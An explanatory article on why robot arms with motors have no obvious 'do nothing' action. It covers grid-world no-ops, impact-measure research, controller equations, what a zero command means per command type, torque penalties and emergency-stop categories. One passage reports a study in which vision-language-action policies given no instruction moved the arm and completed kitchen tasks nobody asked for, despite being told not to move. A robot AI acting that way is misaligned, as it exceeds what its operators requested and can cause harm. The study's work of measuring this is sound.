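# Why continuous-control robots have no obvious action that does nothing

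## What a "do nothing" action is, and why motors complicate it

A null action, or no-op, is the action that counts as an agent doing nothing. Researchers who train artificial agents borrowed the term from programming, where a no-op is an instruction that changes nothing and is used to fill gaps in a program. Many AI safety methods compare what an agent did with what would have happened had it done nothing. Games and board-like simulations include an action for doing nothing, but a robot with motors in its joints has no such action. Its motors must push constantly to hold up a raised arm, and if they stop, the arm falls. Similarly, a moving car that gets no further commands keeps rolling.

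### States, actions and a board of squares

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the field divides the subject into an agent and an environment. At each moment the environment is in some state, which is a complete description of the world. The agent often receives only an observation, a partial description such as a camera image. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns the observation into the next action. The action changes the environment, the agent receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI adds that the environment may also change on its own, which matters when asking what would have happened without the agent.

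The simplest environments in the literature are grid worlds, boards of squares on which the agent occupies one square at a time. The state is the position of everything on the board. Suppose the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Staying put is the null action. Nobody has to work out what it means physically, because the designer wrote a rule that keeps the agent in its square while the rest of the board updates as usual.

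The environment may change a lot even when an agent does nothing. An exercise just before the *Q-learning* section of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook gives an agent the eight moves of a chess king on a board where wind pushes it off course in certain columns. The exercise then proposes a ninth action that causes no movement except the wind's, so an agent that takes it in a windy column still ends up somewhere else. Crafter, a survival game that researchers use as a test environment, has a dedicated no-op command. *CLAW* (2026), a paper on programs that learn to predict how an environment changes, found that some no-op commands came just before a large change in the picture, while some other commands changed almost nothing. The name "no-op" in Crafter therefore describes only what the player pressed.

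Theorists sometimes assume that every agent has an action that does nothing. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a default "no-action" action wherever a problem needs one, without loss of generality, so that the agent can account for the effects of its own inaction. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes a special noop action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Victoria Krakovna, the paper's first author, said on the podcast AXRP that toy environments usually have such an action, but that "in the real world, doing nothing is not so well defined".

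People want a null action to give a machine a safe default when its main program fails, to measure an agent's impact on the world, and to say what the agent is responsible for. On responsibility, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) say in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the agent does not cause bad outcomes that happen by default. They add that the default is not necessarily safe, so a null action that works for measuring impact may be a poor choice when the main program fails.

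### From the policy to the motor

The grid-world agent has a discrete action space, meaning a finite set of moves, so a designer can add a move that does nothing. A robot's action space is usually continuous. Each action is a list of numbers, often one for each joint, and the policy produces a new list many times a second. Each number can fall anywhere in a range, which has no separate entry for "nothing". Zero is a value like any other, and its effect depends on what the numbers stand for.

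In *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a command of zero sets an air compressor's target to half speed rather than turning it off. The agent controls three compressors by sending each a number between −1 and 1, where −1 is off, 1 is full speed, and the target speed rises linearly in between. The designers centred the scale on zero because that is considered good practice for learning algorithms. They then had to define "off" by hand. Any target below 20 revolutions per minute shuts the compressor down, and any target between 20 and the machine's minimum speed becomes the minimum speed.

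In *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, the policy sends 53 numbers, one per joint, 50 times a second. Each number is an offset from the robot's standing posture, so an action of all zeros makes the motors drive the body toward that posture from whatever position it is in.

At least one more layer, the low-level controller, sits between the policy's output and the robot's movement. Sensors measure the angle and speed of each joint, and cameras record the scene. The policy turns these readings into a command, typically a set of target joint angles. The low-level controller, a much simpler and faster program, compares the target angles with the measured ones and computes a joint torque for every motor, which is the turning force the motor applies at a joint, in newton metres (N m). The arm moves, the sensors read the new angles, and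 the cycle repeats.

The arrangement in *Tune to Learn* (2026) is a good specimen. The robot is a Franka FR3, a research arm with seven joints. The learned policy sets target positions at 50 Hz (50 times a second), and the low-level controller computes torques at 1 kHz, so it goes through 20 rounds for each command from above. Its formula is

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{des}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q} + \tau_{\text{ff}}$$

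where $q$ stands for the measured joint angles, $q_{\text{des}}$ for the angles the policy asked for and $\dot{q}$ for the joint speeds. The first term acts like a spring that pulls each joint towards its target, with stiffness $K_p$. The second acts like a damper and resists motion. The third, the feed-forward torque, is an amount the controller adds whether or not the arm is off target.

Control rates vary between robots. In *ENPIRE* (2026), the policy runs at 30 Hz and the joint controllers at 100 Hz. In *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), the policy predicts actions at 25 Hz for an arm that takes commands at 125 Hz, so software splits each action into five small steps.

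The formula also explains why an arm needs torque to keep still. When the arm is at rest exactly on target, the spring and damper terms are both zero, but gravity still pulls on it, so the feed-forward term has to supply the torque that holds it up. ENPIRE's controllers calculate this torque from a model of the arm, which is called gravity compensation, and leave the spring and damper terms to correct only the remaining error. Without gravity compensation, the arm would sag below its target until the spring term grew large enough to hold it. In both cases the motors push the whole time. Control that drives the machine back whenever it leaves a set pose is called position hold.

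### Four senses of doing nothing

"The agent does nothing" can mean any of four things:

- the agent sends no command;
- the agent sends a command of zero;
- nothing moves, in the sense that the agent's own body keeps its position;
- the agent is off, or absent altogether.

On a board without wind, the four readings of "do nothing" give the same result if the designer has numbered staying put as 0 and made it the fallback for a missing move. A program that sends no move, a program that sends 0 and a program that has crashed all leave the piece on its square. Removing the piece from the board would make a difference only if it stood in something's way. This holds even when other things on the board move. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square towards a hungry customer after every action, and the dish advances in the same way under all four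 readings.

Now take a robot arm that holds a full cup of coffee out at arm's length.

If a robot's program sends no command, what happens next depends on how the manufacturer designed the robot. Programs can set the torques of Universal Robots' six-jointed arms 500 times a second with the function *direct_torque(torques, friction_comp=True)*. If the program misses a single time step, the arm switches from torque control to position control, and then needs another command to tell it how to keep moving or to stop. Franka Robotics, which makes the arm in *Tune to Learn*, uses a control unit that should receive a message every millisecond. When a message is missing, the unit fills the gap as if the acceleration or torque had stayed constant. After 20 milliseconds without a message, it stops the control loop with an error.

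Suppose instead that the program sends zero. If the numbers are joint speeds, the arm stays where it is and the cup with it. If they are offsets from a standard posture, as on the *Fiatlux* humanoid, the arm travels to that posture and takes the coffee along. If they are torques and go straight to the motors, the arm falls. On a Franka arm zero torque does something else, because the torque that reaches the joints is

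$$\tau_c = \tau_d + \tau_f + \tau_g$$

Here $\tau_d$ is the torque the user asks for, $\tau_f$ makes up for friction in the motors and $\tau_g$ cancels gravity. When $\tau_d$ is zero, the other two remain. Franka Robotics supplies this as its simplest example controller, called "gravity compensation". The arm supports itself but has no target, so a nudge moves it and nothing brings it back. Universal Robots' function always compensates for gravity too. On the Franka arm, the user enters the mass of a payload through a separate command. If nobody has done this for the cup, the model leaves out its weight and the arm can sink under it.

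If doing nothing means that nothing moves, the arm needs position hold. Of the four readings, this one requires the most from the motors. It also requires defining "still", which is harder than it sounds. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action policies, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. They ran each policy 200 times in a simulated kitchen with the instruction left empty. All six moved the arm in every run, and in 30.5% to 94% of runs, five of them also completed a kitchen task that nobody had requested. Adding "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them.

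Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some data pipelines also delete stationary steps, called no-ops. A policy trained this way has no examples of holding still to learn from. The researchers created such examples for one of the models, defining holding still as zero hand motion with the gripper unchanged, and trained three copies. With no task, these copies almost never touched anything, but they produced small motions that added up over each 300-step run. In two of the three, the arm often drifted more than 5 cm, the distance at which the researchers counted it as having started.

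The same study contains a second definition of holding still. One of its other remedies is a gate that checks, at the start of a run, whether the instruction changes the policy's output, and freezes the arm if it does not. The hand then stays in place with the gripper open. This is harmless before the robot has picked anything up, but a robot holding a cup would drop it even though its hand had not moved.

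The remaining options are to define doing nothing as the agent being off or as its being absent. Switching the arm off removes the torque that was supporting the cup, so the arm drops unless brakes in its joints hold it. If the robot had never been in the room, the coffee would still be on the counter. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein took this second approach in a 2017 paper on low-impact AI, defining inaction as the AI never having been turned on. Once the arm is holding the cup, no torque or target angle that a policy sends can make that true. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2020 that doing nothing, in the sense of switching the agent off, is hard to write as a policy in environments without a built-in noop, and they left the choice of a substitute to later work.

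## A robot arm whose motors are told to do nothing

When a motor on a robot arm applies zero torque, the forces still acting on its joint are mostly gravity and friction. One equation gives both how fast the arm then moves and how much torque would have kept it still.

### The equation of motion

For an arm with any number of joints, engineers write

$$M(q)\,\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q})\,\dot{q} + g(q) = \tau$$

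This is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, for things that turn. On the right, $\tau$ lists the torques the motors apply, one per joint. The terms on the left show how those torques are used.

The first term is inertia, where $M(q)$ measures how strongly the arm resists acceleration $\ddot{q}$. It depends on the pose $q$, because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. It also couples the joints, so accelerating the elbow exerts a torque on the shoulder.

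The velocity terms, $C(q,\dot{q})\,\dot{q}$, contain the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. They matter when a fast arm moves several joints at once, and they are zero when the arm stands still.

The last term, $g(q)$, is the torque needed to balance the arm's own weight. It depends only on the pose, so it remains when the arm is at rest. If the motors apply no torque to an arm at rest, the equation reduces to $M\ddot{q} = -g(q)$, and the arm accelerates unless $g(q)$ is zero. This term is zero when every link hangs straight down or balances exactly upright, or when the joints turn about vertical axes, because gravity exerts no torque about those axes.

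Physics simulators compute an arm's motion by solving the same equation for its acceleration thousands of times. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) trained policies in MuJoCo, a simulator that also adds the forces from contact with other objects.

### One level link

Take a single joint with a horizontal axis and one link, a rod of negligible weight with 5 kg concentrated 0.4 m from the joint. The rod is level. Its inertia is $ml^2 = 5 \times 0.4^2 = 0.8$ kg m². There is no velocity term, since with one joint the centrifugal force pulls along the rod and cannot turn it. Gravity contributes $mgl\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle above level. The equation becomes

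$$0.8\,\ddot{\theta} + 19.6\cos\theta = \tau$$

Holding the link level takes a constant torque of 19.6 N m. The motor does no mechanical work because nothing moves, but it draws current and warms up.

With zero motor torque, the link initially accelerates at 19.6 / 0.8 = 24.5 rad/s². After 0.1 s it has turned about 7 degrees and the weight has dropped about 5 cm. It passes the bottom roughly 0.37 s after release, at about 2.8 m/s. These figures don't depend on the mass, because the initial acceleration is $g/l$, so a lighter arm of the same length falls equally fast but hits less hard.

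*Control Your Robot*, a tutorial for the Genesis physics simulator, loads a model of a Franka arm and warns that it will fall under gravity without some actuation force. The physical Franka arm holds itself up when the commanded torque is zero, so the same command can have opposite effects on the same arm, depending on the software that carries it out.

### Keeping the link still

Position hold uses the spring-and-damper law, here without any feed-forward torque:

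$$\tau = K_p(\theta_{\text{des}} - \theta) - K_d\,\dot{\theta}$$

Without gravity, this method brings the arm to rest at the target from any starting state. *Regulation*, a set of lecture slides from Sapienza University of Rome, proves this by adding the energy stored in the "spring" to the arm's energy of motion. The damper removes energy whenever the arm moves, so the total keeps falling until the arm rests at the target.

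Gravity shifts the resting point, because a spring exerts torque only when it is stretched and holding the weight takes nearly 19.6 N m. At a stiffness of 200 N m/rad, the link comes to rest where $200\,\delta = 19.6\cos\delta$, so it sags about 5.6 degrees and the weight hangs 3.9 cm below where it should be. *Control of Actuators in Robotic Mechanisms*, an older textbook chapter, describes this kind of gravity error in one or more joints of most robots.

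A stiffer spring sags less. Franka Robotics' example code sets the stiffness of the arm's internal joint controller to 3000 N m/rad on every joint, at which the example link would sag by less than half a degree. But a stiffer arm also pushes back harder against a person who gets in the way. Pushing the weight 5 cm aside takes about 60 N at the lower stiffness and over 900 N at the higher one, if the motor can supply that much force.

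Another remedy is to add a term that sums up past error, as in the law that Clemson University's *Motion and Force Control*, a textbook chapter, gives for a single motor:

$$\tau = K_p\,\theta_e + K_i\int\theta_e\,dt + K_d\,\dot{\theta}_e$$

Here $\theta_e$ is the distance from the target. The integral grows until the link is on target, and by then it supplies the whole 19.6 N m. According to Lynch and Park's *Modern Robotics* lecture slides, a larger $K_i$ improves the final position but can worsen the movement on the way there. If 1 kg falls off the link, the integral still supplies the torque for the old load, which is now 3.9 N m too much, and the link rises until the error in the other direction has cancelled the surplus.

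Gravity compensation instead computes the missing torque from a model. With $\tau = 19.6\cos\theta$, the equation of motion reduces to $0.8\,\ddot{\theta} = 0$. The link floats, as the Franka arm does when commanded zero torque, and after a push it keeps turning at the same speed until friction stops it.

But the model has to be accurate. If an extra 1 kg hangs from the end and the model doesn't include it, the motor's torque is 3.9 N m too low. The inertia is now 0.96 kg m², so the link accelerates downward at about 4.1 rad/s² and the weight drops about 20 cm in the first half-second. If the model still includes a 1 kg load that the gripper has already released, the link accelerates upward at 4.9 rad/s².

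With the spring added back, as in ENPIRE's controllers, the unmodelled 1 kg pulls the link only 1.1 degrees below its target instead of making it fall.

### Brakes and gears

Unlike all of these methods, a holding brake needs no power to keep a joint still. In the usual design, a spring clamps the joint and an electric current pulls the clamp open, so a power cut locks the joint. dVRK's *ECM brakes*, from the documentation of a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, explains how to set the two currents such a brake needs. In its worked example, the brake takes 1.48 A to open and 0.465 A to stay open. These joints therefore need constant current to be able to move, whereas a motor needs current to hold a joint still.

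Gears can also hold an arm up. A 100 to 1 gear multiplies the motor's torque by 100 and divides the load on the motor by 100, so the link's 19.6 N m reaches the motor as about 0.2 N m. If friction in the motor and gear exceeds that, the link stays up without power or a brake. Many joints have both a brake and gears. Kollmorgen's *RGM User Manual* (2019) describes a ready-made robot joint with a motor, a brake and a strain wave gear, which is compact and has a high ratio.

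What an arm does without power therefore depends on the make:

- Universal Robots puts a brake in every joint. According to Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power*, a person who has to move the unpowered arm in an emergency must push or pull it hard, until a friction clutch in the brake slips.
- Kinova's Gen3 arm holds its position when it is on. When it is off, a person can turn the joints slowly by hand, and the shoulder joint is stiffer than the rest. The user guide tells buyers to arrange the joints in a stable, balanced position before they mount the arm. Whether an unpowered Gen3 sinks by itself depends on whether its weight, in the pose it happens to be in, overcomes that stiffness.
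- The *User Manual* of Mecademic's Meca500, a small six-joint arm, describes brakes on the first three joints only. Cutting the power frees the wrist, which makes it less likely to pin someone's hand, but the tool may then sink slowly under gravity, and the manual warns that this can injure people.

An arm with no brakes and little friction in its gears would fall like the example link. Low-friction joints are useful in robots that work close to people because they give way when someone pushes them, but the low friction also lets gravity move them.

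### What a command of zero does

A policy outputs numbers, and "the actuator gives them meaning" (Azimi et al.), where the actuator here is the function that turns a command into torque. The table shows what the level link does under each common type of command when the policy sends zero. It assumes a stiffness of 200 N m/rad, a damping of 25 N m s/rad (about the least that prevents overshoot) and 20 commands a second.

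| Command type | What zero asks for | Without gravity compensation | With gravity compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | no push from the motor | falls, at 24.5 rad/s² | floats; keeps moving if it was moving |
| Velocity | a joint speed of zero | sinks at about 0.8 rad/s | stops |
| Absolute position | a joint angle of zero | travels to the zero pose | travels to the zero pose |
| Position relative to the measured angle | no change from the present angle | sinks at about 0.65 rad/s | stays where it is |
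| Position relative to the last target | no change of target | rests 5.6 degrees low | stays, and returns if pushed |

Robots that accept torque commands may automatically add the torque needed to support the arm's weight. The Franka arm does, as the previous section described, but its formula for the final torque has no velocity term, so a program that swings the arm fast has to compensate for Coriolis forces itself. According to Universal Robots' *direct_torque* page, programmers should leave gravity out of their torques because the function always compensates for it. A programmer who overlooks this and adds 19.6 N m to the example link would accelerate it upwards at 24.5 rad/s², the same rate at which it would fall with no motor torque.

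The effect of a zero-torque command also depends on friction compensation. The Universal Robots function by default cancels 70 to 90 percent of each joint's modelled friction, depending on the joint and the type of friction, and a joint with little friction left drifts easily. ROS's *Torque control example*, written for the same arms, moves one joint and sets the friction compensation of the others to zero to keep them steadier.

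**Velocity.** A plain velocity law is a damper with no spring, $\tau = K_v(0 - \dot{\theta})$. Its torque doesn't depend on the link's position, so the link sinks at whatever speed makes the damper's resistance equal the weight. The *Motion Generators* documentation for Isaac Orbit, a robot-learning framework, notes that velocity control often needs gravity compensation and suggests switching gravity off for the arm's links in simulation. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a controller that keeps the spring and adds up the commanded speeds into a target angle, so a commanded speed of zero keeps the target fixed.

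A zero-velocity command tells a moving arm to brake. Franka Robotics computes acceleration from the difference between successive commands, which are 1 ms apart, so going from 1 rad/s to zero in one step requires a deceleration of 1000 rad/s², far beyond the arm's limits. A rate limiter in Franka's software, on by default in recent versions, caps the acceleration, which spreads the stop over many steps. Without the limiter, the jump triggers an error.

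When actions are absolute joint positions, a command of zero can move the arm more violently than letting it fall. Suppose the joint angle is measured from straight down, so that the level link is at 90 degrees. A command of zero then puts the spring 1.57 rad off target, which produces a torque command of 314 N m, 16 times the pull of gravity and in the same direction. Franka's position interface prevents the simplest version of this accident by requiring a program's first command to match the last commanded pose.

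**Relative position.** A relative command moves the target by some amount, and designers differ on what it is relative to. ManiSkill's *Controllers / Action Spaces*, the documentation of a robot simulator, offers both versions:

$$\bar{q}(t) = q(t) + a \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar{q}(t) = \bar{q}(t-1) + a$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the target, $q$ the measured angle and $a$ the command. With $a = 0$ the second version keeps the old target, and the spring stretches once and holds. The first version resets the target to wherever the link is now. If the link has sagged a little since the last command, the sagged angle becomes the new reference, the spring goes slack and the link sags again. Repeated 20 times a second, this lowers the example link at about 37 degrees a second. The arm's program has asked for no change at every single step.

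A zero position command can mean no change from the arm's current position or no change from its previous target. Gravity compensation hides the difference until its model is wrong. With 1 kg of unmodelled load, an arm using the first version sinks at about 7 degrees a second, while one using the second rests 1.1 degrees low. The simulator robosuite uses the first version by default, according to its *Composite Controllers* documentation. Aljalbout and colleagues included both versions among the 13 command types they compared.

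Commands can also set the hand's position or speed instead of the joints'. An arm with seven joints can move its elbow while its hand stays in place, and Aljalbout and colleagues' hand-space controllers use this to push the joints towards a default posture. A command of zero hand speed can therefore leave the hand still while the rest of the arm moves.

OmniGibson, a household simulator from Stanford, includes a function that computes a no-op according to the type of motor command. The function, in *joint_controller*, returns zero for relative position commands and velocity commands, and the current joint angles for absolute position commands. For commands that set a change in velocity, it returns minus the current velocity, so doing nothing means cancelling the motion. For torque, it stops with the error "Cannot compute noop action for effort motor type." Yet a second function in the same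 file, which supplies a default goal when no command has arrived, uses zero for torque.

Grippers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Azimi and colleagues' policy controls the gripper with one number. During training in simulation, values below zero closed it and values of zero or more opened it, so no value meant "leave it as it is", and an output of exactly zero dropped the block. On the physical robot, values below −0.2 closed the gripper, values of 0.9 or more opened it, and values in between kept its previous state. Azimi and colleagues made this change to improve grasping, but it also gave the gripper a null action.

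### Why a learned policy almost never outputs zero

Even where zero means "stay", a learning agent rarely sends it. Azimi and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as did Aljalbout and colleagues. For continuous commands, a PPO policy usually outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for each joint and draws the joint's command at random from that curve. The randomness lets the agent try actions it otherwise wouldn't. Aljalbout and colleagues write that early in training the robot "acts almost randomly".

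A bell curve spreads its probability over a continuous range, so the chance of any single exact value is zero in theory and negligible on a computer. Commands near zero on every joint are also very unlikely. Suppose the commands run from −1 to 1 and each curve is centred at zero with a standard deviation of 1, a common starting value. One joint's command lands within 0.01 of zero about 0.8 percent of the time. The chance that all seven joints of a Franka arm do so at once is about 2 in 10¹⁵. At 25 commands a second, that would happen about once every 600,000 years.

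The extremes are far likelier. Many programs clip any draw beyond the limits back to the limit, and with these settings that happens to a given joint 32 percent of the time. Some 93 percent of commands then drive at least one of the seven joints at exactly full scale. (Other algorithms squeeze the draws smoothly into the range, and then neither zero nor the limits come up exactly.)

How much this matters depends on the command type. Under velocity control, the random commands partly cancel. Azimi and colleagues' physical arm took a new command every 40 ms, and in the picking task a full-scale command meant 0.2 rad/s. With those settings, 12 seconds of clipped random commands would typically leave the example link about 6 degrees from where it started, which is 4 cm at the weight.

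Under torque control the average command is also zero, but gravity still pulls the arm down. An agent that explores around zero torque therefore starts training by dropping the arm. In the level pose, it must learn to produce 19.6 N m before it can learn anything else. *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (2019) reports that torque-controlled learning often needs gravity compensation in practice. With it, the random commands disturb an arm whose weight is already supported.

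After training, engineers usually switch the randomness off and send the centre of each curve. The centre is the output of a neural network, so it is also unlikely to be exactly zero unless training rewarded that. A band like the one on Azimi and colleagues' gripper would let the policy send zero to the joints by treating every small number as zero. Whether the arm then stops or falls would still depend on the low-level controller.

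### Penalising torque

Many simulated benchmarks do include a reward for small commands. At each step they subtract something like

$$c\sum_i \tau_i^2$$

from the reward, where $c$ is a small constant and the sum runs over the joints. Pendulum, a standard test task in which the agent swings a rod upright and balances it, subtracts 0.001 times the squared torque along with larger penalties for angle and speed. Designers add such terms to discourage violent, wasteful movement, and they are good at that.

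The term penalizes holding the level link still, by 19.6² ≈ 385 (times $c$) at every step for as long as the link is held. Letting the link drop and then leaving it to hang at the bottom incurs no penalty. An agent with no other reward would therefore learn to let go of whatever it was holding up.

The penalty for holding the link level depends on which reasonable definition of effort the designer chooses. If the penalty applies to total motor torque, it is above zero because the motors must hold the link up against gravity. On an arm that compensates for its own weight, the penalty can apply only to the torque the user adds, which is zero while the link is held level. A penalty on mechanical work, which is torque times speed summed over time, is also zero for a still arm, however much torque its motors exert to keep it there.

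Benchmarks often penalise the square of the command, whatever the command represents. Under velocity control this favours slow movement, and under relative position control it favours small steps, so in both cases it comes fairly close to rewarding inaction. Under absolute position control it penalises distance from the zero pose, so a robot that holds still in any other pose incurs a penalty at every step.

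Effort is also a poor measure of how much the arm changes its surroundings. An arm can push hard against a wall all day without changing anything. If the example link holds a full cup above a table, relaxing its motor takes the least effort of any action, but the cup drops nearly 20 cm in a fifth of a second.

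## An industrial robot after its emergency stop is pressed

A factory robot has a red emergency stop button that anyone nearby can press. Its designers must decide in advance what the arm will do when the button is pressed, because cutting the power may let the arm fall. Most of the rules for this decision come from two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical equipment.

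IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), or IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and divides stops into three categories. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), or ISO 13850, covers emergency stops and applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### Three categories of stop

A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the machine's actuators, the motors or cylinders that move it. IEC calls this an uncontrolled stop. The machine then coasts until friction, gravity or a brake stops it, and the definition does not require a brake. The withdrawn 2006 edition of ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery*, also counted a mechanical disconnection, such as opening a clutch, as category 0, "with braking as required".

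In a category 1 stop, the motors use their power to slow the machine down, and the power goes off once the machine is still. A category 2 stop begins the same way, but the power stays on afterwards. JVL, a Danish motor manufacturer, reproduces these definitions in the manual for one of its motors because whoever builds the motor into a machine has to choose between them.

On a robot arm with spring-closed brakes in its joints, the order of events differs as follows:

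| Category | Motion | Motor power | Brakes | Sense of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | joints coast until the brakes grip | off at once | start to close when the power goes | the robot is switched off |
| 1 | motors slow the joints to a standstill | off after the standstill | close while the motors still hold the arm | nothing moves, then the robot is switched off |
| 2 | motors slow the joints to a standstill | stays on | can stay open | nothing moves |

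The table omits the two remaining senses of doing nothing, sending no command and sending a command of zero, because its categories describe what happens to the machine's motion and power, whatever its program sends. "Switched off" also means less here than in AI safety, since a category 0 stop disables the motors but the control computer can keep running. A neural network driving the arm could go on producing commands that no motor carries out. After an emergency stop, ISO requires that start commands have no effect on the stopped operations until a person has reset the stop by hand, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

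### What the drive does

A robot's motor gets its power through a drive, an electronic device that switches the current in the motor's windings on and off to create a rotating magnetic field, which turns the motor. A separate standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines safety functions that manufacturers build into drives, and four of them correspond to the stop categories.

Safe Torque Off (STO) keeps the drive from supplying power that could turn the motor. In a typical design, it blocks the switching signals, so the rotating field disappears and the motor produces no torque. The drive can stay connected to the mains, so STO does not protect an electrician from a live cable. *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, from the drive maker SEW-EURODRIVE, equates STO with category 0.

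Safe Stop 1 (SS1) slows the motor and then activates Safe Torque Off (STO), which makes it a category 1 stop. SEW-EURODRIVE lists two versions. SS1-t waits for a fixed time and then removes the torque, whether or not the motor has stopped. SS1-r monitors the deceleration and removes the torque if the speed does not come down as planned.

Safe Stop 2 (SS2) also slows the motor, but then activates Safe Operating Stop (SOS), a sequence that corresponds to category 2. Under SOS the motor keeps its power and holds its position against outside forces, while the drive checks that it stays within a set distance of where it stopped. If the motor moves farther than that, the drive usually removes the torque.

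Each of the four functions leaves the motor in one of two states, either without torque or holding its position under supervision. The difference matters most when something is hanging from the machine.

### Loads that gravity pulls down

Safe Torque Off does not hold up a load or brake a moving one. On a joint with a horizontal axis, it has the same effect as the zero-torque command in the previous section. Machine builders use the terms "gravity-loaded axis" and "vertical axis" for axes such as the lifting axis of a gantry and the shoulder of a robot arm.

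*Stop Categories*, a guide for machine builders, warns that vertical axes that may collapse without power will probably need additional hardware, such as a mechanical brake, to keep the tooling from falling in an emergency stop. Even with a brake, the arm can fall a short distance because the brake takes time to close. Suppose the level link from the previous section (5 kg at 0.4 m) has a brake that closes 50 milliseconds after its current stops and then resists with 40 N m. If the motor and brake lose current at the same time, the weight falls freely for 50 milliseconds, drops 1.2 cm and reaches 0.5 m/s. The brake needs about another 1.2 cm to stop it. The total drop of about 2.4 cm might crush a person's fingers under the tool.

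The link does not drop if the motor holds it until the brake has closed. A category 1 stop on a vertical axis therefore slows the axis, holds the pose, closes the brake, waits for it to grip, and then removes the motor torque. IEC 61800-5-2 includes a function called Safe Brake Control, which supplies a safe signal for operating an external brake.

The brake may also be worn out or have oil on it, which nobody notices while the motor is holding the load. Many drives can therefore run a brake test. With the brake closed and the link level, gravity loads the brake with 19.6 N m, and the motor pushes downwards with about 6 N m more. If the joint angle changes, the brake cannot hold the load with a 30 percent margin, and the machine should not go back into service.

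Some machines also short-circuit the motor's windings when the power goes off. The falling load then drives the motor as a generator, and the resulting current resists the motion. This resistance vanishes at a standstill, so a short-circuited motor can lower a load slowly but cannot hold it still.

The measure needed depends on how heavy the load is and how long someone is exposed to it. A tested brake may be enough for an operator who reaches under a light tool for a few seconds. For a mechanic who works under a heavy tool, it is safer to lower the tool to the floor or prop it up. The machine is then in a rest state, meaning it stays safe with no further control, and neither a motor nor a brake carries the load.

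Even machines that always perform a controlled stop need brakes and supports in case the power fails. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the machine, so it needs power or enough stored energy. If the mains fail, the motors may lose power immediately, which is in effect an uncommanded category 0 stop. *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers industrial robots, has separate clauses on position holding and power loss.

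Holding the load can be dangerous too, because a brake that keeps an arm from falling also keeps it pressed against a person it has trapped. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must not impair functions such as the release of trapped persons, and ISO 10218-1 has a clause on moving the robot without drive power. Two manufacturers have addressed this problem, Universal Robots with friction clutches in its brakes and the maker of the Meca500 with an unbraked wrist.

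### How far a robot travels before it stops

Removing power immediately may or may not be the fastest way to stop a robot, depending on the brakes, the motors and the direction of motion. Suppose the example link is swinging downwards through the level position at 2 rad/s, which is 0.8 m/s at the weight, and its motor can apply up to 60 N m.

In a category 0 stop, the link speeds up during the 50 milliseconds before the brake grips. The brake then has to work against gravity as well as the motion, and the weight stops after about 13 cm and 0.18 seconds. In a category 1 stop, the motor can start braking at full torque immediately, and the weight stops after 1.6 cm and 0.04 seconds. The brake then closes and the power goes off.

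Category 1 does better in these figures because the controller brakes as hard as the motor allows. If the controller slows the link at only 5 rad/s² to protect a fragile load, the weight travels 16 cm in 0.4 seconds, farther than in a category 0 stop. If the link swings sideways about a vertical axis, gravity does not speed it up or slow it down, and the weight travels less than 6 cm in a category 0 stop.

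In a category 0 stop, each joint slows at a rate that depends on its own brake and load, so the hand of a six-joint robot leaves its programmed path. If the controller is still driving the motors, it can slow all the joints together and keep the hand on the path, which matters when the arm is inside a car body.

A real arm's stopping time varies with its pose, planned motion, speed, tool and load, according to Hoffmann's (2024) lecture slides for *Humanoid robots*, a course at the Czech Technical University in Prague. ISO 10218-1 accordingly contains a binding annex on how to measure stopping time and distance, and a clause on what the instruction handbook must tell users about stopping.

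Planners need those measurements to decide how near to a moving robot a person may come. One method, speed and separation monitoring, keeps the distance large enough for the robot to stop before contact. Leaving out allowances for measurement error, the minimum distance is

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s$$

where $S_h$ is how far the person walks until the robot has stopped, $S_r$ how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and $S_s$ how far it moves while braking. Take a person who walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot whose hand approaches at 1 m/s. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot then stops in 0.3, the three distances are 64, 10 and 15 cm, or 89 cm together. A stop that takes 0.6 seconds raises the total to 1.52 m, mostly because the person keeps walking.

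In Hoffmann's case study, the calculated distance was 1.17 m. The system measured the distance to the robot's base, not its links, so the planners had to add the arm's full 0.8 m reach, for a total of 1.97 m. A category 0 stop and a category 1 stop on the same robot can therefore require different amounts of empty floor.

### Why an emergency stop must end with the power off

Machines may use any of the three stop categories. According to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, a machine should have the stop functions that its risk assessment and its work require. An emergency stop, however, must be category 0 or category 1, depending on the risk assessment, and must override all other functions in all modes, according to JVL's account of IEC 60204-1. *Stop Categories* lists ISO 13850 and NFPA 79, an American standard for the electrical equipment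 of industrial machinery, as also limiting emergency stops to these two categories.

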